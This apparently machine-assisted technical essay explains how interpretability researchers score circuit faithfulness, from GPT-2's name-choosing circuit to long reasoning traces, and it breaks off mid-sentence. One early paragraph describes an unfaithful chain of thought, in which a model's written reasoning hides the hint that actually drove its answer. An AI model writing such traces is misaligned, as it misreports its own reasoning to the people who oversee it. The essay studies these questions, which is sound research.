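# Measuring circuit faithfulness when a model's output is a long reasoning trace

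## How circuits are scored when the output is one token

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers often present their findings as a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components, or of the connections between them, that they claim carries out a given behaviour. To test the claim, they disable everything outside the circuit and check whether the network still shows the behaviour. *Circuit faithfulness* is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full network's behaviour on a chosen measure.

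The standard tests score circuits for behaviours that end in a single word. Developers train a *reasoning model*, by contrast, to write out its working, often thousands of words, before it gives a final answer. This working is the *reasoning trace*. Scoring a circuit for an answer at the end of a trace is harder than scoring one for the next word, and even the next-word score depends a good deal on the researcher's choices.

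In work on reasoning models, "faithfulness" can also refer to a *chain of thought* (another name for the written trace), which is faithful if it accurately describes what led the model to its answer. Suppose a hint in the prompt leads the model to answer C, but the trace presents a derivation that never mentions the hint. That trace is unfaithful. Circuit faithfulness is a property of a researcher's description of the model's internals, so a circuit can score perfectly even if the model's traces are fabricated. From here on, "faithfulness" by itself means circuit faithfulness.

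### A circuit for choosing between two names

A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In one forward pass, it computes a score called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. To write longer text, a program picks one token, adds it to the input and runs the model again.

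GPT-2 small has twelve layers. Each layer contains twelve *attention heads*, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and one *MLP block* (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. Every head and block reads from a running total at its position, the *residual stream*, and adds its output back to it, so any component can influence any later one. Researchers draw this as a graph with components as nodes and influences as edges. A circuit is a part of that graph.

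*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-studied circuit in a language model. The paper tests GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object. The researchers generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by its *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences the average was 3.56, which corresponds to making the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

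Wang and colleagues attribute most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes. *Duplicate token heads* respond to a name that has already occurred, here John. *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from John. *Name mover heads* then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two smaller classes, *previous token heads* and *induction heads*, supply the duplicate signal by another route. *Negative name movers* lower the correct name's logit, though Wang and colleagues could only guess why. *Backup name movers* copy the correct name only when the regular name movers are disabled.

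The main tool for finding such heads is *activation patching*. An activation is the value that a component outputs on a particular input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the technique as three forward passes. The researcher runs the model on the original sentence and saves all the activations, then runs it on a corrupted version that lacks the relevant signal (for example, one with different names), and finally repeats one of the runs with a single component's activation copied in from the other. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, while copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Wang and colleagues mostly used a narrower variant, *path patching*, which changes only what one head passes directly to a chosen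 set of later components. They used it to work backwards from the logits, looking at each stage for the heads that fed the ones they had already found.

Researchers test the finished circuit by *ablation*, which means replacing a component's activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input to remove its specific contribution. Wang and colleagues rejected zero because it is arbitrary and later components may rely on an earlier one's usual output. They instead replaced each head's activation with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This average keeps what those sentences share, such as the grammar, but removes the information about which name occurred twice.

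### Faithfulness in numbers

F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the average when the researcher has ablated everything outside the circuit C. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads, never MLP blocks. They found that F(M) was 3.56 and F(C) was 3.10, a gap of 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference.

That percentage treats a logit difference of zero as the floor, but a model with every component in question ablated need not score zero. Later work subtracts the floor. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods whose initials stand for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, use this formula, where ∅ is the "empty circuit", the model with all components ablated:

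faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Wang and colleagues report no value for F(∅), so this example uses two hypothetical ones. If F(∅) were 0.20, the circuit's faithfulness would be (3.10 − 0.20) / (3.56 − 0.20) = 2.90 / 3.36, or about 0.86. If it were −1.00, the faithfulness would be 4.10 / 4.56, or about 0.90. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the empty circuit. Scores can also fall outside this range. For instance, a circuit that leaves out the negative name movers may favour Mary more strongly than the full model does, and so score above 1.

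### Completeness and minimality

A circuit can score well on faithfulness even if it leaves out much of the mechanism. If a model has two separate mechanisms for the same task and either is enough, a circuit containing just one of them would be perfectly faithful. Something close to this happens in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over.

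Their remedy is a criterion of *completeness*, which requires the circuit and the model to stay close whenever the same parts are missing from both. Formally, for every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In the imaginary model, let K be the one mechanism the researcher found. The circuit without K is empty and fails, the model without K still has its spare and succeeds, and the large gap exposes the omission.

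The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check every K. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and then whole classes of heads, and both gave small gaps. They then used a greedy search, building K one head at a time from heads that widened the gap. It found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete by their strictest test, and the subsets this search found mixed heads from several classes in ways they could not interpret.

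The criterion is still useful, as one of their comparisons shows. They stripped the circuit down to a naive version without backup or negative name movers. This version came within 0.1 of the full model, compared with 0.46 for the proper circuit. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that the naive version was incomplete, even though it looks like the better explanation on faithfulness alone.

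Later papers use the word "completeness" for a simpler test. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ablate the circuit itself, keep everything else, and require the score to drop to the fully ablated level:

completeness = (F(M without C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name. One test case is subject–verb agreement, where the model must continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 neurons from the MLP blocks had nearly perfect scores on both measures for this task.

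When K is the whole circuit, the gap in Wang and colleagues' criterion becomes |F(∅) − F(M without C)|, which is the absolute value of the numerator in the later formula. The later test therefore checks only one of the millions of subsets, and a circuit can pass it while failing on others. The naive circuit is a plausible example. Ablating all of it from the full model leaves the backup name movers but removes the S-inhibition heads that would direct them to the right name, so the score should fall a long way and the circuit would probably pass the later test. When only the name movers are ablated, the backups maintain the full model's score while the naive circuit's score drops sharply, so the circuit fails Wang and colleagues' criterion. Readers who see a circuit described as "complete" need to know which of the two tests it passed.

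*Minimality* guards against the opposite fault, a circuit padded with parts that do nothing. The obvious check is to remove one head and look for a drop, but redundancy spoils it, because a useful head may have a substitute. Wang and colleagues therefore allow the researcher to remove other heads beforehand. A circuit is minimal if for every component v there is some set K of other components such that

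|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. Take one of the three duplicate token heads. With the other two gone, the circuit still scores 1.90, and removing this one as well brings it down to 0.60, a change worth 37% of the model's logit difference. At the other extreme, the weakest backup name movers shift the score from 0.45 to 0.41, about 1%. Wang and colleagues count that as nontrivial, which seems generous.

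None of these criteria establishes that a circuit is specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models, then tested each task after ablating its own circuit or another task's. Ablating the task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more, depending on the search method. The criteria also don't identify a unique circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the same search repeatedly on one copying task and got circuits with different edges, which tests showed were interchangeable.

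### The score depends on the ablation

The 87% for the name circuit is less solid than it sounds. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the same circuit under small and reasonable-looking changes of method and got results ranging from below 0% to above 100%. They count six choices that a researcher must make:

- how finely to divide the model (heads, blocks, neurons);
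- whether to ablate nodes, single edges or whole paths;
- what value to substitute;
- whether to treat token positions separately;
- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

Substituting activations from a single other sentence gave lower scores than substituting averages. Ablating edges gave higher scores than ablating nodes. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so ablating edges at those positions fits their claim best. That method gave a median score well over 100%. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly found that, on their copying task, keeping all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, as many studies do, inflated a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections that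 the search had selected.

The score even depends on whether you average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose, as an invented example, that the full model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.1 on two prompts and the circuit has 3.0 and 0.3. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.65 / 2.05, or 80%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average to 188%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher scores, and that a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. They also found that scores varied widely among ordinary prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

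Miller and colleagues doubt that any one ablation method is correct, because the ablation partly determines what the task is. They show this with a tiny transformer whose program is known exactly. One of its connections carries only information about token positions. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit has to include the connection. Substituting the activation from another input preserves the information, since positions are the same in every input, so the circuit can leave the connection out. For the names task, zero ablation would require the circuit to include whatever makes the model predict a name at all, whereas mean ablation would require only the parts that choose between names. A faithfulness score is therefore close to meaningless unless the ablation method is reported with it.

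### One number for many circuit sizes

The researcher also chooses the circuit's size, since an automated search usually ranks components by importance without setting a cutoff. Ranking now takes little compute. Exact activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every edge, but *edge attribution patching* approximates all of those results at once. It multiplies the difference between a component's clean and corrupted activations by the gradient of the score, which is the rate at which the logit difference changes as the receiving component's input changes. This linear estimate can be poor, so a common refinement, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs.

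Mueller and colleagues' benchmark compares search methods across a range of circuit sizes. For each method, they take ten circuits that keep between 0.1% and 100% of the model's edges, compute the faithfulness of each, and plot faithfulness against size. The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line where faithfulness equals 1, and 0 is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding the parts that make a model do well, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm behind a behaviour, including unwanted behaviour. On the names task, across four models, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients had CMDs between 0.01 and 0.04, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits.

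*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalizes methods for correctly identifying harmful components. If a method assigns high importance to the negative name movers, its small circuits will include them, which lowers the faithfulness of those circuits and increases the distance.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection to CPR in *Matryoshka Attribution*. Logit difference is unbounded, so overshooting the model at one circuit size can hide failures at others. Their own method leads the benchmark's public ranking with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A method whose circuits matched the model exactly at every size would score about 1, so a higher score doesn't mean a closer match to the model. They add that large circuits dominate the area, because half of the size axis lies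 between the circuit with 50% of the edges and the complete model. A random ordering collects about 0.25 from the climb to 1 along that stretch. Their alternative, *compactness*, uses the share of inputs on which the circuit ranks the right token above the wrong one, which can't exceed 1. It averages this share over a logarithmic scale of sizes, which gives small circuits more weight. They acknowledge that compactness misses partial effects too weak to change which token ranks higher.

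### What these scores take for granted

All of these methods read the model's output at a single position, right after the prompt, so even a short answer can be too long. Mueller and colleagues included simple sums such as 13 plus 25, but had to leave Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen model families out of that task because these models treat each digit as a separate token, which makes the answer 38 two tokens long.

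The scores also require a right token and a wrong token that the researcher can name in advance. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the single-token answer, which makes success easy to score, as one reason for choosing the names task. The logit difference leaves out everything else the model might have written. In Wang and colleagues' sentences, the model gave the right name an average probability of 49%, and nearly all the rest went to tokens that don't affect the score. Some researchers instead use the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. It covers the whole vocabulary, but still at only one position. An average logit difference also gives little indication of whether the circuit makes the same errors as the model.

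Patching requires pairs of inputs that line up token by token, because it copies the activation at, for example, the tenth position of one sentence into the tenth position of another. For this reason, Wang and colleagues used only one-token words. Two passages written by a model will rarely line up this way.

The logits are a fixed function of the input, so one forward pass gives the exact score for a prompt, and scores are averaged only over prompts. When a program samples tokens and feeds them back into the model, the same prompt can lead to different texts, and the effect of a small change in an early token can grow over the many tokens that follow.

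The fast search methods need a score with a usable gradient, such as logit difference. Scoring whether the final answer was correct doesn't provide one, because picking a token is a discrete step: a slight change in an activation either leaves the chosen token the same or changes it. Exact patching works without gradients, but Mueller and colleagues found it too slow for their larger models, even when each test took a single forward pass.

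## What changes when the output is a long sampled text

Let x be a prompt and y = (y₁, …, y_T) the text that a model writes after it, the final answer included. The full model M draws each token at random from its next-token probabilities, given the prompt and the tokens already written. The probability of the whole text is therefore a product of T factors:

P_M(y | x) = P_M(y₁ | x) × P_M(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P_M(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

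Running a circuit C with everything outside it ablated defines a distribution P_C in the same way. In the names task we compared two pairs of logits, but here we compare two distributions over texts, each with too many possible outcomes to list. The behaviour the circuit is supposed to explain is some function of y, such as the answer on the last line.

### What the score could compare

One option, *fixed-trace scoring*, is to run both the full model and the circuit on a text the full model has already written and compare their next-token predictions at every position. This takes little compute, because a single forward pass gives the predictions at all 8,000 positions of an 8,000-token text, and it involves no random sampling. It also has a usable gradient, so the fast search methods still work. But the circuit's own predictions never become part of its input.

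Under *free generation*, the full model and the circuit each sample their own text, so the researcher can compare their *final-answer distributions*. This takes many *rollouts*, each a complete sampled continuation up to the final answer. Suppose the full model answers 42 in 80% of rollouts and 41 in 15%. A faithful circuit should reproduce both figures, even if 41 is a mistake. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) also scores a circuit against the full model's choice rather than the correct label, but it ranks a fixed set of single-token answers and doesn't use free generation. Rollouts take a lot of compute because each new token needs its own forward pass. A hundred rollouts of 8,000 tokens need 800,000 passes.

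The researcher may instead care about a *trace property*, a quantity computed on the whole text, such as its length or how often the model backtracks. Measuring it also requires rollouts, but the property may have little to do with the answer.

A circuit can do well on any one of these targets and badly on the others. It might match the model's predictions almost everywhere along a fixed trace but still get the answer wrong because it missed one important token. It might reach the same answers in half as many words, or backtrack as often as the model does without correcting any errors. So a claim that a circuit is faithful "on reasoning" is incomplete unless it names the target. With current software, the target that takes the least compute is also the easiest to measure. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, requires users to write their own module for generation-time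 measures that its built-in options can't express.

### How small differences add up

Fixed-trace scores and free generation are mathematically related. The KL divergence between the two distributions over texts is the average, over texts that the full model writes, of

log [ P_M(y | x) / P_C(y | x) ]

Both probabilities are products, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum of T terms, one for each token. Now hold the tokens before position t fixed and average the t-th term over the full model's choice of next token. The result is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions after that prefix. Averaging over prefixes as well gives the *chain rule*:

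KL(P_M ‖ P_C) = Σ_t E_{y<t ∼ P_M} [ KL( P_M(· | x, y<t) ‖ P_C(· | x, y<t) ) ]

Here y<t stands for the tokens before position t, and E for the average over prefixes that the full model writes. The rule is exact and doesn't assume that errors at different positions are independent. The left-hand side can therefore be estimated position by position. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) samples texts from one model, computes the exact divergence between the two models' predictions at each position, and adds these up. The estimate is right on average, and less noisy than one that uses only the probabilities of the sampled tokens.

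Suppose the divergence averages 0.01 nats per token (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). This is small, about the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time. Over 8,000 tokens, it adds up to 80 nats.

By the data-processing inequality, applying the same function to two random texts can't increase the KL divergence between their distributions. The final-answer distributions therefore diverge by at most 80 nats, and the same bound holds for trace length or any other property of the text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) uses the same inequality to show that extracting an answer from a text can't add information about the target.

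A bound of 80 nats excludes almost nothing. If the full model always answers 42, the bound allows both a circuit that answers 42 with probability e⁻⁸⁰, or about 2 in 10³⁵, and a circuit that always answers 42 and differs from the model only in its wording. To guarantee with Pinsker's inequality that no answer's probability differs by more than five percentage points, the whole-trace divergence must be at most 0.005 nats. That is about 0.0000006 nats per token, 16,000 times less than in the example, and it seems very unlikely that an ablated model would match the full model that closely.

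A circuit can match the model on almost every token and still rarely produce the same long text. Suppose that both always take their most probable token (*greedy decoding*) and agree with probability 99.9% at each step, independently of earlier steps. The chance that they write the same 8,000-token text is 0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.03%, and the first disagreement comes after about a thousand tokens on average. These figures depend on the independence assumption. If the disagreements all fell in half of the traces, with about 16 in each, the per-token agreement would still be 99.9%, but half of the texts would be identical.

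With random sampling, identical text is not a usable standard, because two rollouts of the full model will nearly always differ. Different texts can also give the same answer. Majumdar gives the example of code, where many token sequences, with different variable names or even different algorithms, meet the same specification. Mathematical working can vary in the same way, and a later section describes a replacement model (a model with some parts replaced by an interpretable approximation) that can still reason despite token-level errors. But a single wrong minus sign can make an otherwise identical text wrong.

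### Prefixes that the full model never writes

Another problem with the per-token average is that it covers only prefixes written by the full model. In free generation, the circuit continues from its own text. After its first unusual token, it may be continuing from a prefix the full model would almost never produce. Its close match to the full model on that model's own prefixes is then poor evidence of what it will do next.

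Researchers in imitation learning have studied this for years, in a setting where a learner copies an expert from recordings, for instance of someone driving, and then has to act alone. The full model corresponds to the expert and the circuit to the learner, although nobody trained the circuit to imitate anything. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the learner's errors compound, with a bound that grows as the square of the number of steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a version in which a learner that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. For ε = 0.001 and T = 8,000, the bound is 64,000 mistakes, which is more than the number of tokens in the text, so it guarantees nothing.

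Still, some cases are very bad. Ross and colleagues quote a formula for the expected number of mistakes in one sequence-prediction example where the predictor's input is its own previous output. A running record of whether a count is odd or even behaves this way, because one mistake makes every later entry wrong until another mistake corrects it. A predictor with a 0.1% error rate makes about 8 mistakes in 8,000 entries if it receives the correct previous entry each time. If it uses its own previous entry instead, the formula gives about 3,750 mistakes.

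Errors in most reasoning do less damage than this, since a model can correct a bad sum. Ross and colleagues have a smaller bound for such cases, uTε, where u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it gets itself into. As an invented example, suppose that no single wrong token lowers the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point if the full model writes the rest. Then u is 0.01, and with the same ε and T the circuit's accuracy is at most 8 points below the model's (0.01 × 8,000 × 0.001 = 0.08). A researcher could probe u by transplanting partial traces and letting the full model finish them, as a later section describes. But u is a worst case, and there may be a few tokens in a proof where a single error lowers the chance of a correct answer by far more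 than a point.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) explains why the bound contains T squared. One factor of T comes from the learner drifting away from the expert's situations. The other appears only if every step can add to the total loss in reward. If the total reward can't exceed R, the bound is proportional to R × T × ε. When only the correctness of the final answer counts, R is 1, which removes one factor of T. In the running example, however, T × ε is still 8, while a gap in accuracy can't exceed 1.

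Their main theorem removes the other factor too. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, as under greedy decoding, the learner's shortfall is at most

4R × D²

where D² is the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the two distributions over complete trajectories. T no longer appears. The proof works with the probability that expert and learner disagree anywhere along the trajectory. This probability is the same whichever of them is in control, because (in the greedy case) their texts are identical up to the first disagreement. A similar theorem, with an extra term for the expert's randomness, covers sampling.

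This helps learners but, I think, not circuits. A learner that can in principle copy the expert exactly can reduce the whole-trajectory distance with more demonstrations, however long the trajectories are.

Ablation instead gives the circuit a fixed error that more data cannot remove. Foster and colleagues call this case *misspecification* and find that the dependence on length remains when the error per step is fixed. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) likewise points to simple cases in which a misspecified next-token predictor amplifies its errors. The theorem still applies to a circuit, but it uses a distance that grows with the length of the text. In the greedy example, the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the text is 99.97%.

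Experiments by Foster and colleagues suggest that the task also matters. Their imitators of a simulated walker and of an Atari player did no worse on longer runs. But their imitators of a small language model that closes open brackets in the right order got worse as the strings grew, which they attribute to longer strings requiring a more complex expert. Majumdar's theory links the build-up of errors to how output tokens depend on one another. It gives an upper limit on the accumulated error when dependencies are short-range and a lower limit when they are long-range. A trace that reuses an early result thousands of tokens later has at least some long-range dependencies.

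### Scoring a text that already exists

As a partial step toward scoring long sampled outputs, some researchers score a short text that they supply instead of a single token. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) defines two scores for such texts. Sun uses such scores to measure the effect of ablating each edge alone, but the same formulas could score a whole circuit.

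*Next-token patching* fixes an expected text, such as the digits of a correct sum, and adds up the KL divergences between the original and altered models' predictions at each token. *Joint-token patching* measures the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole texts. By the chain rule, this equals the per-token total averaged over the texts the original model might write.

A two-token example, with invented numbers, shows how far next-token and joint-token patching can differ. The original and altered models both start the answer with 3 in 90% of cases and with 4 in the other 10%. For the second token, they diverge by 0.02 nats after a 3 and by 1.5 nats after a 4. If the expected text starts with 3, next-token patching gives 0.02 nats. Joint-token patching gives 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.5, or about 0.17 nats, because it also includes the divergence after a 4.

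Sun notes that the joint version is hard to compute when the text is long. It is easier to estimate, by sampling several texts from the original model and scoring the altered model on each. The divergence still gives almost no weight to prefixes that only the altered model would write. Reversing it, to KL(P_C ‖ P_M), would put the weight on the altered model's own prefixes, but would require sampling from every circuit under test.

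Patching needs a second input that lines up with the first, and open-ended answers rarely come with one. Sun therefore pads the prompt to the length of its sampled response, saves the activations, and copies them into a run on the response. The baseline is then a model that has written nothing. However, padding puts the model in an unusual state, and Miller and colleagues' results on ablation choices give reason to expect that the scores depend on this choice of baseline.

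In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) tested whether scoring whole answers would change their results. They had extracted circuits for ten tasks using only the first answer token, and measured how well each circuit performed on the other tasks. For four tasks whose answers can run to several tokens, they then rescored the same circuits in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on complete answers. One of these tasks asks which part of an expression to calculate first. The answer for 6 + 2 * 5 is "2 * 5", but the first-token score covers only the 2. The whole-answer score is the average log-probability per token of the right answer, minus the same average for the answer to a corrupted version of the question.

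Scoring complete answers instead of first tokens hardly changed the results for arithmetic in words, and the results for converting expressions between symbols and words were broadly similar. On the "calculate first" task, however, circuits for subject–verb agreement, gendered pronouns and word categories had surprisingly high first-token scores for circuits unrelated to arithmetic. They scored between 0.31 and 0.35, against 0.57 for the task's own circuit. Their scores fell on complete answers, as did those of most of the language circuits. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a complete subexpression is harder to produce than its first token. If so, these circuits' first-token scores reflected getting only the start of the answer right.

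The evidence comes from only one model and answers of a few tokens. The comparison also scores every circuit relative to the task's own circuit, so it can't show whether a circuit found on the first token reproduces the rest of its own task's answer. Averaging per token is reasonable for short answers but would be a poor choice for a trace, because a circuit that was 5 nats worse at one decisive token and perfect at the other 7,999 would be only about 0.0006 nats worse on average.

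A supplied text also excludes other correct answers. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), a model may name the objects in a box in any order, so the paper checks whether each of the k correct objects is among the k most likely first tokens. That works for a short list of objects, but a theorem has too many acceptable derivations to list, so it is easier to let the circuit write one and check the answer.

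### Separating the writer from the reader

If a circuit under free generation gives fewer correct answers than the full model, there are two possible reasons. It may write worse reasoning, or it may fail to draw the right answer from good reasoning. Crossing the two roles separates them. Either the model or the circuit writes the trace, the researcher stops it before the answer, and then either the model or the circuit reads it and answers. This gives four accuracies. The figures below are invented, for two hypothetical circuits in the same model:

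| Writer of the trace | Reader who answers | Accuracy, circuit A | Accuracy, circuit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Full model | 80% | 80% |
| Full model | Circuit | 76% | 45% |
| Circuit | Full model | 50% | 78% |
| Circuit | Circuit | 45% | 44% |

The *direct effect* of the ablation is the part that remains when the trace is held fixed. For circuit A, it is 80 − 76 = 4 points. The *through-text effect* is the part caused by changes to the trace. With the full model as the reader, it is 80 − 50 = 30 points for circuit A. For circuit B, the direct effect is 35 points and the through-text effect is 2 points.

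Circuits A and B score almost the same under free generation, at 45% and 44%, but they have different gaps. A is missing much of what the model needs to write its reasoning. B writes reasoning nearly as well as the full model but is missing whatever turns that reasoning into an answer. Fixed-trace scoring on the answer alone would rate A as close to perfect.

The two effects needn't add up to the total. A's total loss is 35 points, but its two effects sum to 34, because replacing the reader lowers accuracy by 5 points on the circuit's traces and by 4 on the model's. When the gap is larger, the size of each effect depends more on which role the researcher swaps first, and a report should give all four accuracies.

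The design can also show where in the trace the damage happens. To prove their milder bound, Ross and colleagues consider runs in which the learner takes the first t steps and the expert takes the rest, then increase t one step at a time. The resulting changes in expected cost add up to the total difference between the learner and the expert. A researcher could similarly have a circuit write the start of the trace and the full model write the rest, move the switch later, perhaps a paragraph at a time, and look for the point where accuracy drops. This changes the reader's role, since the full model now writes the remaining reasoning and may correct the circuit's mistakes.

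Where the trace stops matters a great deal. If it already contains "so the total is 42", the reader only has to copy a number, and a small direct effect shows only that the circuit can copy. If the trace stops too early, the reader must finish the calculation without writing out the steps, which even the full model may be unable to do.

Accuracy can also hide differences. Two systems that are each right on 80% of problems may give different answers on as many as 40% of them, if their mistakes fall on different problems. Comparing final-answer distributions problem by problem avoids this but needs many rollouts. With a hundred rollouts on one problem, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points, which is as large as circuit A's direct effect.

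## Keeping the trace fixed and reading the answer token

Researchers can still use the logit measures from the names task if the altered model doesn't have to generate any text. They give it a finished trace, or the beginning of one, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". The next token is then the answer, or at least the start of it, and a single forward pass gives its logit. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 use this method. One changes the model's activations, while the other two change only the input text.

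### Patching an answer from one trace into another

DeepSeek made its distilled R1 models by training smaller models to imitate its large reasoning model, R1. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, used activation patching on three of them, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models must choose which of two objects fits a given context. For example, one prompt is "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and its counterpart replaces the pentagon with a hexagon. Both offer the same candidates, so the logit of 5 minus the logit of 6 should be positive for the pentagon and negative for the hexagon.

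OpenAI's o1 model wrote 200 such pairs, and in 103 of them the candidates were single tokens for all three models. Each distilled model then wrote its own traces and answers. Zhang and colleagues discarded responses longer than 3,000 tokens. This left 59 pairs for the 8B model, 67 for the 7B model and 22 for the 1.5B model, which tended to write longer traces.

Two traces about different shapes don't line up token by token, so the researchers aligned only the endings. They replaced the end of each trace with a fixed phrase stating the answer, in one of two wordings, and ended the answer section with another fixed phrase that stops just before the answer. They then added padding tokens at the start of each section until the lengths matched. These edits can change the model's prediction, so the researchers discarded samples whose logit difference after alignment was above 5 or below -5.

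Each patch copied the residual stream at one token and one layer from the clean run into the corrupted run. The researchers patched the tokens of the trace's closing phrase and the last few tokens before the answer. They scored each patch by how far it moved the logit difference (LD) towards its clean value:

normalized logit difference = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. In the pentagon example, patching the token that states the answer in the trace raised the score to about 0.5 at most.

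Zhang and colleagues conclude that such patches can reliably change the final answer, but they don't report how often it flipped, and a score of 0.5 doesn't always mean that it did. If the clean logit difference is 4 and the corrupted one is −4, a score of 0.5 brings the corrupted run to 0, a tie. If the two values are 2 and −6, the same score brings it to −2, and the model still gives the corrupted answer.

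Patching the stated answer in the trace had a strong effect in the earlier layers, which faded in the later ones. At about the depth where it faded, patching the last token before the answer began to have an effect. This held across the test pairs and both closing phrases. It suggests that attention heads in the middle layers copy the answer from the trace to the output position, much as the name movers copy a name in GPT-2 small. The effect was stronger when the trace put its answer in a LaTeX box, the format of the final answer. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the repeated format triggers induction heads, which continue earlier patterns.

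By the time the patched token appears, however, the model has already solved the problem and written down the result. The experiment therefore locates where the model copies a stated answer, but doesn't test how it determined that a pentagon has five sides.

### Corrupting one step of the reasoning

A second approach is to put an error into the text. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) take a correct chain of steps, corrupt step k (an arithmetic step might become "15 × 2 = 32") and delete every step after it. They then measure how far the model's preference for the right answer falls, using *Normalized Logit Difference Decay* (NLDD).

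For each chain, they take the highest logit among the tokens that count as correct, subtract the highest logit among all other tokens, and divide by a constant S. S is the average spread of the model's logits on clean chains, and its purpose is to make models with different logit scales comparable. The score is then

NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

If the clean margin is 8 and corruption lowers it to 2, NLDD is 75%. If corruption raises it to 12, NLDD is −50%. Both margins contain the same S, so it cancels, and only the division by the clean margin has any normalizing effect. Dividing by a small clean margin can produce an extreme percentage, and Ye and colleagues exclude only examples whose clean margin is almost exactly zero. They also calculate a percentage for each example before averaging, the order that inflated scores for the names circuit. The 95% confidence interval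 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic runs from 69 to 122.

Ye and colleagues tested three models on 100 examples each of three tasks: bracket matching (Dyck-n), logical deduction about invented categories (PrOntoQA) and school arithmetic (GSM8K). None of the models is a reasoning model, and the chains have 8 to 16 short steps. Arithmetic depended heavily on the chain, with an average NLDD of 96.7% for Llama, 96.1% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 61.5% for Google's Gemma 2 9B. On logical deduction, Gemma answered 99% of questions correctly but had an average NLDD of −52.5%, so corrupting its chain made it more confident in the right answer. Ye and colleagues think that Gemma has already computed the answer and that the chain interferes. But they also cut the chain at the corrupted step, so Gemma's confidence may have risen because the chain was shorter.

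Their main claim is about a *reasoning horizon*, the step (other than the first) at which corruption has the largest average effect. They place it at 70–85% of the chain and report that later steps have little effect on the answer, or even a harmful one. Their own step counts are less tidy:

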